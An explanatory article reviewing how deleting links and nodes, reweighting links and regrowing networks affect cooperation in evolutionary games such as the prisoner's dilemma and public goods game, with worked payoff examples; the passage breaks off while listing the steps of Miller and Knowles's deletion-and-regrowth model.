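# Deleting links and nodes to promote cooperation in evolutionary games on networks

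## Games on networks and ways of deleting links and nodes

An evolutionary game on a network models how cooperation spreads or dies out among players who each interact with only some of the others. Each node is a player, and each link connects two players who play a game with each other. A player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. After a round of games, players compare earnings, and those who did badly tend to copy the strategy of a neighbour who did better. This copying represents reproduction in biology and imitation in the social sciences.

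In the simplest models the network stays fixed, while in coevolutionary models it changes along with the players' strategies. Perc and Szolnoki (2009) review coevolutionary models in *Coevolutionary games* and trace them to papers by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2001 and by Ebel and Bornholdt in 2002. In these models, players may drop a neighbour who exploits them, or a player who earns too little may vanish together with all its links. A researcher can also delete a link before the game starts to see whether cooperators then do better. Whether deleting links or nodes helps cooperation depends on the game, how players count their earnings, how they copy each other's strategies and the shape of the network.

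### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), even though two cooperators do better than two defectors (R > P). In a well-mixed population, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, defectors therefore always get higher average payoffs than cooperators and eventually replace them.

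The weak prisoner's dilemma, which Nowak and May introduced in 1992, reduces the four payoffs to one parameter, T, by fixing R = 1 and P = S = 0. It is called "weak" because P no longer exceeds S, so a cooperator facing a defector earns the same as another defector would, which makes the game a mild test of cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) varied T and S separately and found that a negative S held cooperation back more than a high T did.

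The donation game keeps the strict ordering. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the other player receives a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays nothing. Two cooperators each get b − c, and two defectors each get 0. When only one player cooperates, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets −c. Dividing all four payoffs by b − c makes them comparable with those of games in which R = 1. If b/c = 2, the rescaled payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

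| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | above 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donation game | b | b − c | 0 | −c |
| Donation game, rescaled to R = 1 | b/(b − c) | 1 | 0 | −c/(b − c) |
| Donation game with b/c = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A larger b/c makes the game easier for cooperators. At b/c = 10, the rescaled temptation is only about 1.11 and the sucker's payoff about −0.11.

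### Fitness

A player's fitness is what it has earned from its neighbours, computed as either accumulated or averaged payoff. Accumulated payoff is the sum over all neighbours, and averaged payoff is that sum divided by the player's degree, which is its number of neighbours. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, a defector with ten neighbours, six of them cooperators, has an accumulated payoff of 9 and an averaged payoff of 0.9. A defector with two neighbours, both cooperators, accumulates only 3 but averages 1.5, so which of the two is fitter depends on the measure.

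Whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged hardly matters when all nodes have the same degree, because dividing every payoff by the same number doesn't change their ranking. The choice matters a great deal when degrees differ. For example, with accumulated payoffs and T = 1.5, a cooperator with twenty neighbours, half of them defectors, earns 10, while a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 6, simply because the cooperator plays more games.

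### How strategies spread

An update rule turns differences in fitness into changes of strategy. Three rules account for much of the work on deletion.

*Imitation in proportion to the payoff difference.* Player i picks one neighbour j at random. If j has earned no more than i, nothing happens. If j has earned more, i copies j's strategy with probability

(fitness of j − fitness of i) / (T × the larger of the two degrees).

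This is the form for the weak prisoner's dilemma; in general, T − S replaces T. The denominator is the largest possible difference between the two players' accumulated payoffs, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If i has earned 2, j has earned 10, the larger degree is 10 and T = 1.6, then i copies j with probability 8/16 = 1/2.

*The Fermi rule.* Player i again picks a random neighbour j, and copies it with probability

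1 / (1 + exp[−β(fitness of j − fitness of i)]).

The parameter β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 a player copies a neighbour with probability 0.5 regardless of payoffs, and at very large β it copies every neighbour who has earned more and none who has earned less. In between, players sometimes copy a neighbour who has earned less, which never happens under proportional imitation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, mostly used β = 0.005, at which a neighbour who is ahead by 10 is copied with probability 0.51. Perc and Szolnoki warn against using the rule on networks with unequal degrees, because the same β then means a different amount of noise for different players. Proportional imitation avoids this problem but has no adjustable noise level.

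Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their fitness. In *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, Meng and Masuda (2022) define fitness as 1 + η × payoff, where 1 is a constant baseline and the game payoff is averaged over neighbours. Selection is called weak when η is small, meaning that the game is one influence among many on who reproduces. Suppose the dead player had three neighbours, two cooperators with an average payoff of 2 each and a defector with 4. At η = 0.01 their fitnesses are 1.02, 1.02 and 1.04, so a cooperator takes the site with probability 2.04/3.08, or 66.2 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent without the game.

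In simulations with strong selection, researchers usually measure the success of cooperation by the fraction of cooperators after many thousands of rounds. Under weak selection, they use the probability that a single cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, spreads its strategy to the whole network. This probability would be 1/N if payoffs had no influence, so selection favours cooperation when the probability exceeds 1/N. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c)* is the value of b/c above which selection favours cooperation.

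### Regular, random and scale-free networks

In a regular network, every node has the same degree k. Rings and square lattices are regular, and so are random regular graphs, in which each node has k randomly chosen partners. In an ordinary random network, pairs of nodes are linked at random, so degrees vary, though most stay close to the average. A scale-free network has a few hubs, which are nodes with degrees far above the average, and many nodes with few links.

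The Barabási–Albert procedure is the usual way to build a scale-free network. It starts from a few nodes and adds one node at a time, each with m links to existing nodes. Under this rule, called preferential attachment, the probability of linking to a given node is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees, so nodes that already have many links tend to gain more. In the resulting network, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as 1/k³. With m = 2 the average degree is about 4, but about one node in 270 has forty or more links. The oldest nodes become the hubs and tend to be linked to one another.

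### Why structure helps: clusters

On a network, cooperators can form clusters and earn most of their payoff from each other. Nowak and May showed this on a square lattice, where clusters of cooperators survived next to defectors who would have wiped them out in a well-mixed population.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, turned the idea into a formula for the donation game under death-birth updating and weak selection. On a large regular network, selection favours cooperation if

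b/c > k.

A player has died, and a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete for the empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The empty site counts equally for both, so it drops out of the comparison. The cooperator bears a cost c for each of its k links, or ck in total, and the defector bears none. Because strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, cooperators sit next to cooperators more often than defectors do. An approximate calculation based on pairs of neighbours shows that, on average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperating neighbour among its k − 1 others, which adds b to its payoff. The cooperator's advantage is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

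Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulation runs per setting, on networks of 100 and 500 nodes with average degrees from 2 to 10. It held well on regular networks. It was less accurate on random and scale-free networks, where k is the average degree and b/c > k seems necessary but not quite sufficient. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* likewise puts (b/c)* at about the average degree on large networks with unequal degrees, if all players update equally often. An exact formula for (b/c)* exists for any connected network.

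The condition for selection to favour cooperation depends strongly on the update rule. If a random player either keeps its own strategy or imitates a neighbour, in proportion to fitness, the condition rises to b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating, where a player reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. Under this rule, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a partner, so both receive the same benefits while only the cooperator bears the cost.

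The rule provides the simplest argument for deleting links. Halving the degree of a regular network from 10 to 5 lowers the benefit needed for cooperation from ten times the cost to five. Real networks can have much higher degrees. *Cooperation Prevails* cites averages of 15 for co-authors in biology and 30 for film actors. At such degrees, cooperation would need benefits much larger than the costs, or some mechanism besides a fixed network.

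### Why structure helps: hubs

The hub effect arises in a different setting, where payoffs strongly affect copying and degrees are very unequal. An example is a hub with ten neighbours in the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.6, accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation.

If the hub and all ten neighbours cooperate, the hub earns 10. If one neighbour with no other links switches to defection, it earns 1.6 from the hub, and the hub still earns 9. The hub will not copy a neighbour that earns less than it does, but the defector copies the hub with probability (9 − 1.6)/16, or 46 per cent, each time it updates. When it does, the hub earns 10 again.

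If the hub defects while its ten neighbours cooperate, it earns 16 at first, more than any cooperating hub of its size could. But its neighbours copy it, and each one that does so lowers the hub's payoff by 1.6, until all ten defect and the hub earns 0. If one of the ten then copies a cooperator elsewhere in the network and has two cooperating partners there, it earns 2 while the hub earns 1.6 from exploiting it, so the hub may copy it. Once the hub cooperates, its payoff rises with each neighbour that switches to cooperation.

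So a hub that cooperates makes its neighbourhood more profitable for itself, while one that defects makes it less profitable. Ichinose, Tenguishi and Tanizawa (2013), in *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change*, give the same explanation, and *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) repeats it for a game played in groups. The effect depends on players accumulating their payoffs. According to *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007), several studies found that the advantage of scale-free networks disappears when players average their payoffs instead.

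The simulations in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* show how large the effect can be. Santos and colleagues used networks of 10,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. On Barabási–Albert networks, defectors died out at every temptation up to T = 2 as long as S was above zero. Strictly speaking, the game is then a snowdrift game, because being exploited is better than mutual defection. With S below zero, cooperators survived larger losses from being exploited than they did in the well-mixed population.

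Hubs do not guarantee cooperation, though. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) argues that the number of hubs matters less than whether cooperators occupy them, and that a direct link between two hubs leaves a network vulnerable to defection. Santos and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. When they shuffled the links of Barabási–Albert networks, keeping every node's degree but breaking up the links among hubs, cooperation fell. Work by Rong and colleagues, which Ichinose and colleagues summarise, may reconcile the two findings. Defection was favoured when hubs mostly linked to other hubs, and hubs had limited influence when they rarely linked to each other. Cooperation was highest between these extremes, roughly where Barabási–Albert networks lie.

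### Three questions about any deletion

Models of deletion differ in many details, so their results can look contradictory when they only answer different questions. It helps to compare studies by whether links or nodes are deleted, how those links or nodes are chosen, and what replaces them.

Deletion methods differ first in whether they remove links or nodes. Deleting a node removes a player and all its links, so deleting one hub can remove more links than deleting dozens of ordinary players.

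Links or nodes may be deleted at random or according to a stated property such as degree, fitness or strategy. Rules based on strategy warrant some suspicion. Perc and Szolnoki point out that cooperation unsurprisingly thrives if a modeller simply has cooperators link with cooperators and defectors with defectors. They ask for rules that treat both strategies alike, with defectors as skilled as cooperators at choosing partners.

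After a link or node is deleted, some models leave the gap open, some create a new link, and some add a new player. The four models below show this range. In *Coevolution of public goods game and networks*, which has a survival cost, players never copy each other. The mix of strategies changes only because poor players disappear and newcomers choose their strategies at random.

| Study | Deletes | Chooses by | Puts in the gap |
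|---|---|---|---|
| Ichinose and colleagues | one node per generation | chance, or highest degree | a newcomer with a random strategy, whose links follow chance or preferential attachment |
| *Coevolution of public goods game and networks* | nodes | fitness below a survival cost | newcomers with random strategies |
| Santos and colleagues, *Cooperation Prevails* | links with a defector at one or both ends | strategy, then a comparison of fitness | a link to a random neighbour of the dropped partner |
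| Meng and Masuda | one link, before the game | calculated effect on (b/c)* | nothing |

What replaces the deleted links or nodes affects how to interpret a result. A model that deletes links and adds none lowers the average degree, and by the rule b/c > k that alone should help cooperators, whichever links it removes. If cooperation then rises, the cause may be the sparser network rather than the choice of which links to delete. Ichinose and colleagues, and Santos and colleagues in *Cooperation Prevails*, keep the numbers of nodes and links constant, so in their models a change in cooperation has to come from who is linked to whom.

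## Deleting nodes and links at random or by number of connections

Network scientists often test a network by deleting nodes and checking whether the rest stays connected. Random deletion represents accidental failures, and deleting the highest-degree nodes represents a deliberate attack. Scale-free networks tolerate failures well but attacks badly, because many of their paths run through a few hubs. In 2009 the physicist Matjaž Perc tested whether cooperation on these networks is also vulnerable to attacks. Later studies also tested other games, link deletion, and models in which newcomers replace the deleted players.

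### Deleting players and leaving the gaps open

According to Ichinose and colleagues, Perc started from Barabási–Albert networks and deleted a fraction of the nodes, either at random or in descending order of degree, without replacing them. The remaining players played either the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game (T > R > S > P) and copied each other by proportional imitation.

In both games, cooperation was extremely robust to random deletion but declined quickly when Perc deleted the nodes with the most links. The decline was steepest at high temptation to defect, where deleting a small fraction of these nodes left few cooperators.

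Deleting nodes at random affects hubs much less than deleting the most connected nodes. If 10 per cent of nodes are deleted at random, the surviving nodes lose about 10 per cent of their neighbours on average. In a network with an average degree of 4, a hub with 100 neighbours keeps about 90 while the average degree falls to 3.6, so the hub still has about 25 times as many links as the average node. A few hubs will be deleted, but most will survive.

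Deleting the best-connected nodes removes far more links per node than deleting nodes at random. In a large Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of 4, the best-connected 1 per cent of nodes have 24 or more links each. Deleting them removes more than a fifth of all links, whereas deleting 1 per cent of nodes at random removes about 2 per cent of links.

Cooperation spreads from hubs. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* traces this on a double star, a network of two linked hubs that each have many neighbours of their own. When cooperation takes over the whole network, it usually occupies one hub, forms a stable cluster around it, then occupies the other hub and finally reaches the remaining nodes, a sequence that cannot happen without hubs.

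The effect of temptation also makes sense because cooperation can survive without hubs when temptation is low, but depends on them at T = 1.5. In *Steering cooperation*, Takemoto (2024) simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks with and without hubs, with an average degree of 8. Cooperators remained the majority only up to about T = 1.15 on ordinary random networks, which lack hubs, but still made up about 90 per cent of players at T = 1.5 on Barabási–Albert networks, which have them.

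Deleting the hubs also makes the network sparser. In the example above, deleting the top 1 per cent lowers the average degree from 4 to about 3.1, which should make cooperation easier by the rule b/c > k. That rule assumes weak selection, and Meng and Masuda found that deleting a single link usually lowers (b/c)* under that assumption. In Perc's simulations, however, payoffs strongly affected copying, and losing the hubs evidently harmed cooperation more than any benefit from sparseness helped it.

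### Deleting the links of hubs in a public goods game

In *Impact of link deletions on public cooperation in scale-free networks*, Jiang, Perc and colleagues (2011) kept all the players and deleted links attached to the best-connected ones. The players played a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Cooperators pay into a common pot and defectors pay nothing. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, then shared equally among all members of the group, whether or not they paid.

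Suppose five players each have 1 to invest and r = 3. If all five cooperate, the pot grows to 15 and each receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one defects, the pot grows to 12 and everyone receives 2.4, so each cooperator has a net gain of 1.4 and the defector has a net gain of 2.4. In a group of n players, an investor gets back r/n of each unit invested, here 0.6.

A player with k neighbours on the network belongs to k + 1 groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. In the paper's payoff formula, a cooperator divides a total investment of 1 equally among its groups, so a hub with 49 neighbours puts 1/50 into each of its 50 groups. The accompanying text instead describes a cooperator investing 1 in every group, which would raise the hub's total investment to 50. The formula is probably the more accurate description of the model, since the paper's calculations use it.

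Jiang and colleagues built Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 players with an average degree of 4, or about 10,000 links. They deleted a chosen number of links attached to the highest-degree players, then started the game with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Players updated their strategies by proportional imitation.

Deletion mostly reduced cooperation. Deleting 4,000 links made cooperation much lower at almost every value of r but left the network almost entirely connected. The network broke up at around 5,000 deletions, and beyond 6,000 its largest connected part contained only a small share of the players. Fragmentation therefore cannot have been the main cause of the drop in cooperation.

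Jiang and colleagues argue that cooperation falls because deletion reduces inequality in earnings. They estimated what players would earn if cooperators were scattered at random over the network. For well-connected players, expected earnings rise roughly linearly with degree, because each additional group pays out about the same amount. Earnings are therefore as unequal as degrees. A few players are very rich, and their neighbours readily copy them. In the simulations, deleting the hubs' links removed the highest earnings, and cooperation fell, especially at low r.

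At low r, however, the share of cooperators fell sharply to a minimum as links disappeared, then rose slightly with further deletions but stayed far below its original level. Jiang and colleagues call the number of deletions at this minimum "optimal", meaning optimal for defection. They attribute the slight recovery to small groups of cooperators that became so isolated, though not completely cut off, that defectors could hardly reach them.

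Every further deletion lowered cooperation only in a narrow range of r. Above r = 3.74, deletion had practically no effect, because returns were high enough for cooperation to survive without hubs. Small groups probably contribute to this. About half the players in the original network have only two neighbours, so about half the groups have three members. At r = 3.74, an investor in such a group gets back 1.25 for each unit invested, although a defector in the same group still does better.

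### Attacks on links, and the cost of relying on hubs

Wang and Liu (2016), in *The effect of link-based topological changes and recoveries*, also deleted links, but ranked them by edge degree, which measures how well connected the nodes at each end of a link are. Deleting the top-ranked links was an efficient way to let defectors displace cooperators, and networks with very unequal degrees fared poorly. They then compared ways to repair the network and concluded that restoring its connectivity was crucial. That conclusion concerns recovery, so it is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that cooperation can collapse while the network is still connected.

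In a later paper, *Constructing Robust Cooperative Networks using a Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm* (2017), Wang and Liu looked for networks that would both sustain cooperation and stay connected under attack. Their search algorithm rearranged the links but kept the numbers of nodes and links fixed. The robustness score is the share of nodes in the largest connected part, averaged over an attack that removes nodes one by one. It cannot go much above 0.5, since even a perfectly connected network shrinks as it loses nodes. The results below are averages for networks of 200 players with an average degree of 4, playing the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 2.

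| Network selected for | Share of cooperators | Robustness score | Typical shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 99.4% | 0.03 | star-like, with a few dominant hubs |
| A compromise | 52.6% | 0.15 | between the two |
| Robustness | 3.1% | 0.31 | onion-like, with similar nodes linked to each other |

The networks that were best for cooperation thus fell apart fastest. Wang and Liu measured cooperation only on the intact networks, but Perc's result suggests that it would be low after an attack, and a star-like network has little left to support cooperation once its hubs are gone.

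### Interfering with hubs without deleting them

Deleting a hub removes a player that earns a high payoff, serves as an example for others to copy and connects parts of the network. Several studies interfere with one of these roles without changing the network.

In *Collective influence in evolutionary social dilemmas*, Szolnoki and Perc (2016) stopped the most influential 2 per cent of players from passing on their strategies. These players kept their links, kept playing and could still copy others. Szolnoki and Perc averaged each player's payoff over its neighbours, which on its own removes the hubs' advantage. When all players were equally likely to be copied, cooperation collapsed as soon as the temptation to defect, T, exceeded 1. They restored the advantage by making some players more persuasive than others.

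In one version, persuasiveness was proportional to degree. Cooperation was high, and blocking the top 2 per cent, who were the main hubs, did not lower it significantly. The hubs' neighbours took over their role, since they could still pass on successful strategies and many were also well connected.

In another version, persuasiveness depended on what physicists call collective influence. At depth 1, a player's collective influence is

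(its degree − 1) × (the sum of its neighbours' degrees, each reduced by 1).

A player with four neighbours, two of degree 20 and two of degree 2, scores 3 × (19 + 19 + 1 + 1) = 120, while a player with ten neighbours of degree 2 scores 9 × 10 = 90. Players who connect hubs can therefore score highly even if they have few links. With persuasiveness based on this measure, most of the population cooperated up to T = 4, but blocking the top 2 per cent did much more damage to cooperation, because the remaining players had little influence and the blocked players had connected the clusters.

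So a player's degree is not always the best guide to how much cooperation depends on that player. The small effect of blocking hubs is consistent with Perc's earlier result, because the blocked hubs still kept the network connected, and under averaged payoffs they had no extra earnings to lose.

An attacker can also take over hubs instead of deleting them. In *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game*, Li and Duan (2014) compared deleting nodes with taking them over. Taking nodes over leaves the structure of the network unchanged, which isolates the effect of what those players do. In the deletion attacks, cooperation could be either robust or fragile, depending on a parameter of the attack. In *Nodes Having a Major Influence to Break Cooperation*, Simko and Csermely (2013) started a single node as a defector and measured how far cooperation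 broke down in the rest of the network, which they call the node's game centrality. Hubs had high game centrality in a network of interacting yeast proteins.

Even when no one deletes them, hubs support cooperation only if players copy those who are successful. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* found that the advantage hubs get from their payoffs became fragile once players also tended to conform.

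### Changing the strength of links

Takemoto's study borrows adversarial attacks from research on neural networks, where tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can cause a large error. Takemoto made each link slightly stronger or weaker instead of deleting any. A link's weight, initially 1, multiplies the payoff a player gets from that neighbour. In every round, an algorithm estimated whether raising or lowering each weight would produce more cooperators in the next round, and set the weight to 1 + ε or 1 − ε accordingly. At ε = 0.2, for instance, a weakened link has 80 per cent of its original weight.

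The simulations used 1,000 players, and Takemoto averaged the results over 100 runs. On ordinary random networks with a temptation of T = 1.25, changes of 15 per cent raised the share of cooperators from about 20 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. On Barabási–Albert networks at T = 1.95, changes of 20 per cent raised it from about 20 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. Random changes of the same size did not raise the share on any of the model networks when tested at temptations where cooperation had been low. An older method, which strengthens or weakens links according to whether a player earns more than its neighbours, had a slight effect.

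When Takemoto reversed the direction of the changes, they destroyed cooperation even more easily. On Barabási–Albert networks at T = 1.5, changes of 20 per cent cut the share of cooperators from about 90 to about 5 per cent, although every hub kept all its links. Four networks from online social platforms gave similar results in both directions, with smaller effects on the sparsest one.

The method needs far more information than deletion by degree, because it uses each player's current strategy and earnings to recalculate the weights every round. Since it selects by strategy, Perc and Szolnoki's warning about rules that favour cooperators by design applies to it. The comparison with random changes shows that precise targeting works, but it doesn't show that targeting by degree alone would raise cooperation.

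### Replacing each deleted player

In the deletion studies so far, the network shrinks or thins out. Ichinose and colleagues studied a population where people continually leave and arrive. They started with Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 players, with an average degree of about 4 and randomly assigned strategies. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma, accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation.

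In each generation, all players updated their strategies at the same time. Then one player was deleted, either at random or because it had the highest degree, and a newcomer with a random strategy replaced it. The newcomer received two links, or fewer if the deleted player had fewer than two. Any remaining links were added between other pairs of players, so if a hub with 100 links was deleted, the newcomer received two and the other 98 went elsewhere in the network. Links attached to random players under random addition, and by preferential attachment under preferential addition.

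Ichinose and colleagues ran each simulation for 10,000 generations, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000 and repeated this for 20 networks. By then, even random deletion would have replaced about six in seven of the original players. The results therefore describe networks built largely by the replacement rule, rather than slightly damaged Barabási–Albert networks.

| Deleted player | New links | Cooperation | Hubs at the end | Degree correlation |
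|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (unaltered network) | none | highest | yes | about zero |
| random | preferential | highest of the four combinations | some | negative |
| random | random | in between | no | positive |
| highest degree | preferential | in between, low even at small T | no | negative |
| highest degree | random | lowest | no | about zero |

With random deletion and preferential addition, cooperators kept a relatively large share even at high temptation. Random deletion rarely hits a hub, and preferential addition gives the surviving hubs new links. When the highest-degree player is deleted in every generation, preferential addition cannot compensate, because any new hub is soon deleted too.

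#### Degree variance

To measure how unequal the degrees were, Ichinose and colleagues used

V = (mean of the squared degrees − square of the mean degree) / mean degree.

They call this the degree variance, although it is the usual variance divided by the mean. It is 0 in a regular network and about 1 in an ordinary random network. For a Barabási–Albert network of 5,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, a rough calculation gives about 6.

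Hubs dominate this number because the formula squares each node's degree. A node with 100 links adds 10,000 to the sum, while a node with two links adds 4. In the same rough calculation, the best-connected 1 per cent of nodes account for half of the mean squared degree. Deleting them lowers V from about 6 to about 2, whereas deleting 1 per cent of nodes at random hardly changes it. *Simultaneous Degradation of Percolation and Cascade Robustness Under Targeted Hub Removal* (2026) uses the same property of squares to explain why a network without its hubs breaks up more easily when it loses links at random.

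Degree variance (V) declined in all four models with replacement. It dropped steeply in the early generations when the highest-degree player was deleted, and much more slowly under random deletion. Random deletion with preferential addition preserved most of the variance. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that degree variance mainly determines what happens to cooperation, and Perc had likewise linked the decline of cooperation to degrees becoming more equal.

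They also considered degree correlation, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. It is positive if hubs mostly link to hubs and negative if hubs mostly link to poorly connected nodes. Rong and colleagues had found that cooperation on fixed networks was highest when the correlation was near zero, but here the combination with a correlation near zero had the least cooperation. Both combinations with preferential addition had negative correlations, but only one preserved cooperation well. Degree correlation therefore seems to be secondary when the network keeps changing.

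The evidence that degree variance (V) explains cooperation is good but indirect. Ichinose and colleagues compared four ways of changing a network, each of which affected many properties at once, rather than varying V alone. Other studies show that V cannot be the whole explanation. When Santos and colleagues shuffled links without changing any node's degree, and therefore without changing V, cooperation fell. Takemoto also removed cooperation by changing link weights without deleting any links. Unequal degrees seem to let cooperation survive high temptation in these models, but who links to whom, and how strongly, also matters.

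#### Damage rather than promotion

Every combination of deletion and replacement lowered cooperation below its level in the unaltered Barabási–Albert network. When Ichinose and colleagues describe cooperation as most robust under random deletion and preferential addition, they mean that it fell least under that combination.

Part of the loss may come from the newcomers rather than the new structure, since half of them arrive as defectors and the unaltered network receives no newcomers. The effect is probably small, with one newcomer among 5,000 players per generation, but a control in which newcomers inherited the deleted player's links would have settled the question.

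The choice of starting network also limits what these experiments can show. A Barabási–Albert network with accumulated payoffs is already among the most favourable settings for cooperation, so deletion by degree can reduce it a lot but raise it only a little. Models that instead delete the least successful player keep cooperating hubs, because these earn high payoffs. In networks that start without hubs, even random deletion can promote cooperation.

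### Random deletion on lattices

*Disordered Environments in Spatial Games* studied a square lattice, which has no hubs, and found that leaving some sites permanently empty could increase the share of cooperators among the remaining players. The gaps held the boundaries between cooperators and defectors in place. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) compares the empty sites to natural defences in a landscape, which keep defectors from invading clusters of cooperators. Leaving a few sites empty helped, but when half were empty, cooperation was lower in some of the conditions that had supported it before.

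In *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) looked for the best density of players. They emptied a random fraction of the nodes once, before the game, and used a version of the Fermi rule with little noise. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation peaked at an intermediate density on all four lattices they tried. Defectors could easily invade clusters of cooperators when there were too many players, and cooperators could not form clusters when there were too few. At high temptation the peak disappeared, and additional cooperators only gave defectors more players to exploit.

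The peak was close to the percolation threshold, the density above which the remaining players form a connected cluster that spans the lattice. It was usually slightly above this threshold, which Wang and colleagues explain by the presence of defectors, because cooperators then need a higher overall density to form a spanning cluster of their own. However, they quote the standard thresholds for deleting links at random, whereas they deleted nodes, for which the thresholds are higher. This may be a simpler explanation.

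| Lattice | Threshold quoted | Standard threshold for deleting nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Honeycomb | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Triangular | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Cubic | 0.25 | 0.31 |

A player with no neighbours has nobody to copy and keeps its initial strategy, so an almost empty lattice stays at about the 50 per cent cooperators it started with. The peak in cooperation at intermediate density is more informative than this low-density share, because players there interact and cooperation spreads by imitation.

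Wang and colleagues also tried myopic updating, in which a player doesn't imitate others but considers only whether switching strategy would raise its own payoff against its neighbours' current strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the peak then disappeared and cooperation declined as the lattice filled up. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern among players who stayed in place and learned from their own payoffs.

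## Deleting the least successful players and regrowing the network

In *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, Miller and Knowles (2015) deleted the players who earned the least, rather than choosing players at random or by degree. They added deletion to an earlier model in which a network only grows. They let a network grow to 1,000 players, deleted the lowest earners, let it grow back, and repeated the cycle for thousands of generations. For comparison, they also ran the cycle with random deletion.

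### A network that grows around its fittest players

In *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2008), players play the weak prisoner's dilemma while their network is still forming, and newcomers link to high earners. Perc and Szolnoki credit this linking rule to Ren and colleagues, who used it with the snowdrift game in 2006.

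The network starts with three cooperators who all link to each other. Ten newcomers join between one round of the game and the next. Each cooperates or defects with equal probability and makes two links. The probability that a given link goes to player i is

(1 − ε + ε × fitness of i) / (the sum of the same expression over all players).

Fitness is the accumulated payoff from the latest round, and ε sets how strongly it affects a player's chance of receiving the link. At ε = 0, every player is equally likely to receive it. At ε = 0.5, a player who has earned 10 is 11 times as likely to receive it as a player who has earned nothing (5.5 against 0.5). At ε = 0.99, the first player is 991 times as likely (9.91 against 0.01). Players copy each other by proportional imitation. Growth stops at 1,000 players.

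For a given temptation T, cooperation was highest when ε was close to 1, and the networks were then scale-free. A defector earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours, which should help it attract newcomers, but a successful defector turns its neighbours into defectors. Players with only defecting neighbours earn nothing, so hardly anyone links to them. A newcomer who joins a cluster of cooperators and cooperates makes the cluster fitter, which attracts further newcomers.

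Even so, the largest hubs were mostly defectors while the network was growing, especially at high T. Cooperators mostly had intermediate degrees. A defecting hub earns T times as much as a cooperating hub with the same neighbours, so it gains links faster, and half of its new neighbours are cooperators it can exploit. When growth stopped, defecting hubs no longer gained new cooperators to exploit. Cooperators then took over the hubs and their share of the population rose, as long as T was below about 2.5. Above that, too few cooperators were left to take over the hubs, and cooperation died out.

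### Why defecting founders block cooperation

Poncela and colleagues always started with three cooperators. Miller and Knowles (2016), in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks*, started the same model with three defectors and found much less cooperation. They attribute the difference to the first few payoffs.

Three cooperating founders each earn a total of 2 from one another. A newcomer that links to two of them earns 2 if it cooperates and 2T if it defects, so founders and newcomers start with similar fitness. Three defecting founders earn nothing from one another, but each earns T from every cooperator that links to it. A newcomer that links only to these founders earns nothing, whatever its strategy.

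Suppose T = 1.5 and a defecting founder gains six new neighbours, three of them cooperators. The founder now has eight neighbours and earns 4.5. If one of the three cooperators has earned nothing and compares itself with the founder, it copies the founder with probability 4.5/(1.5 × 8) = 3/8. At ε = 0.99, the founder is also about 450 times as likely as that cooperator to receive the next newcomer's link. Fitness-based attachment therefore tends to link new cooperators to successful defectors, whose strategy they may then copy.

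Once its neighbours have all become defectors, the founder earns nothing either. This creates a growing core of defectors who earn almost nothing and convert most cooperators that attach to the core's edge. When the network reaches 1,000 players in generation 100, the links become permanent and players can then only copy each other. Defectors took over in all ten example runs at T = 2.2.

### The cycle of deletion and regrowth

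Each generation in Miller and Knowles's model has up to four steps.

1. Every player plays the weak prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs.
2. Every player compares itself with a random neighbour and may copy it by proportional imitation.
3. Ten newcomers with random strategies join. Each makes two links by the fitness-based rule, with ε = 0.99.
4. If the network has reached 1,000 players, the least fit X per cent disappear with all their links. If players tie, the oldest go first. Anyone left without a link disappears too.

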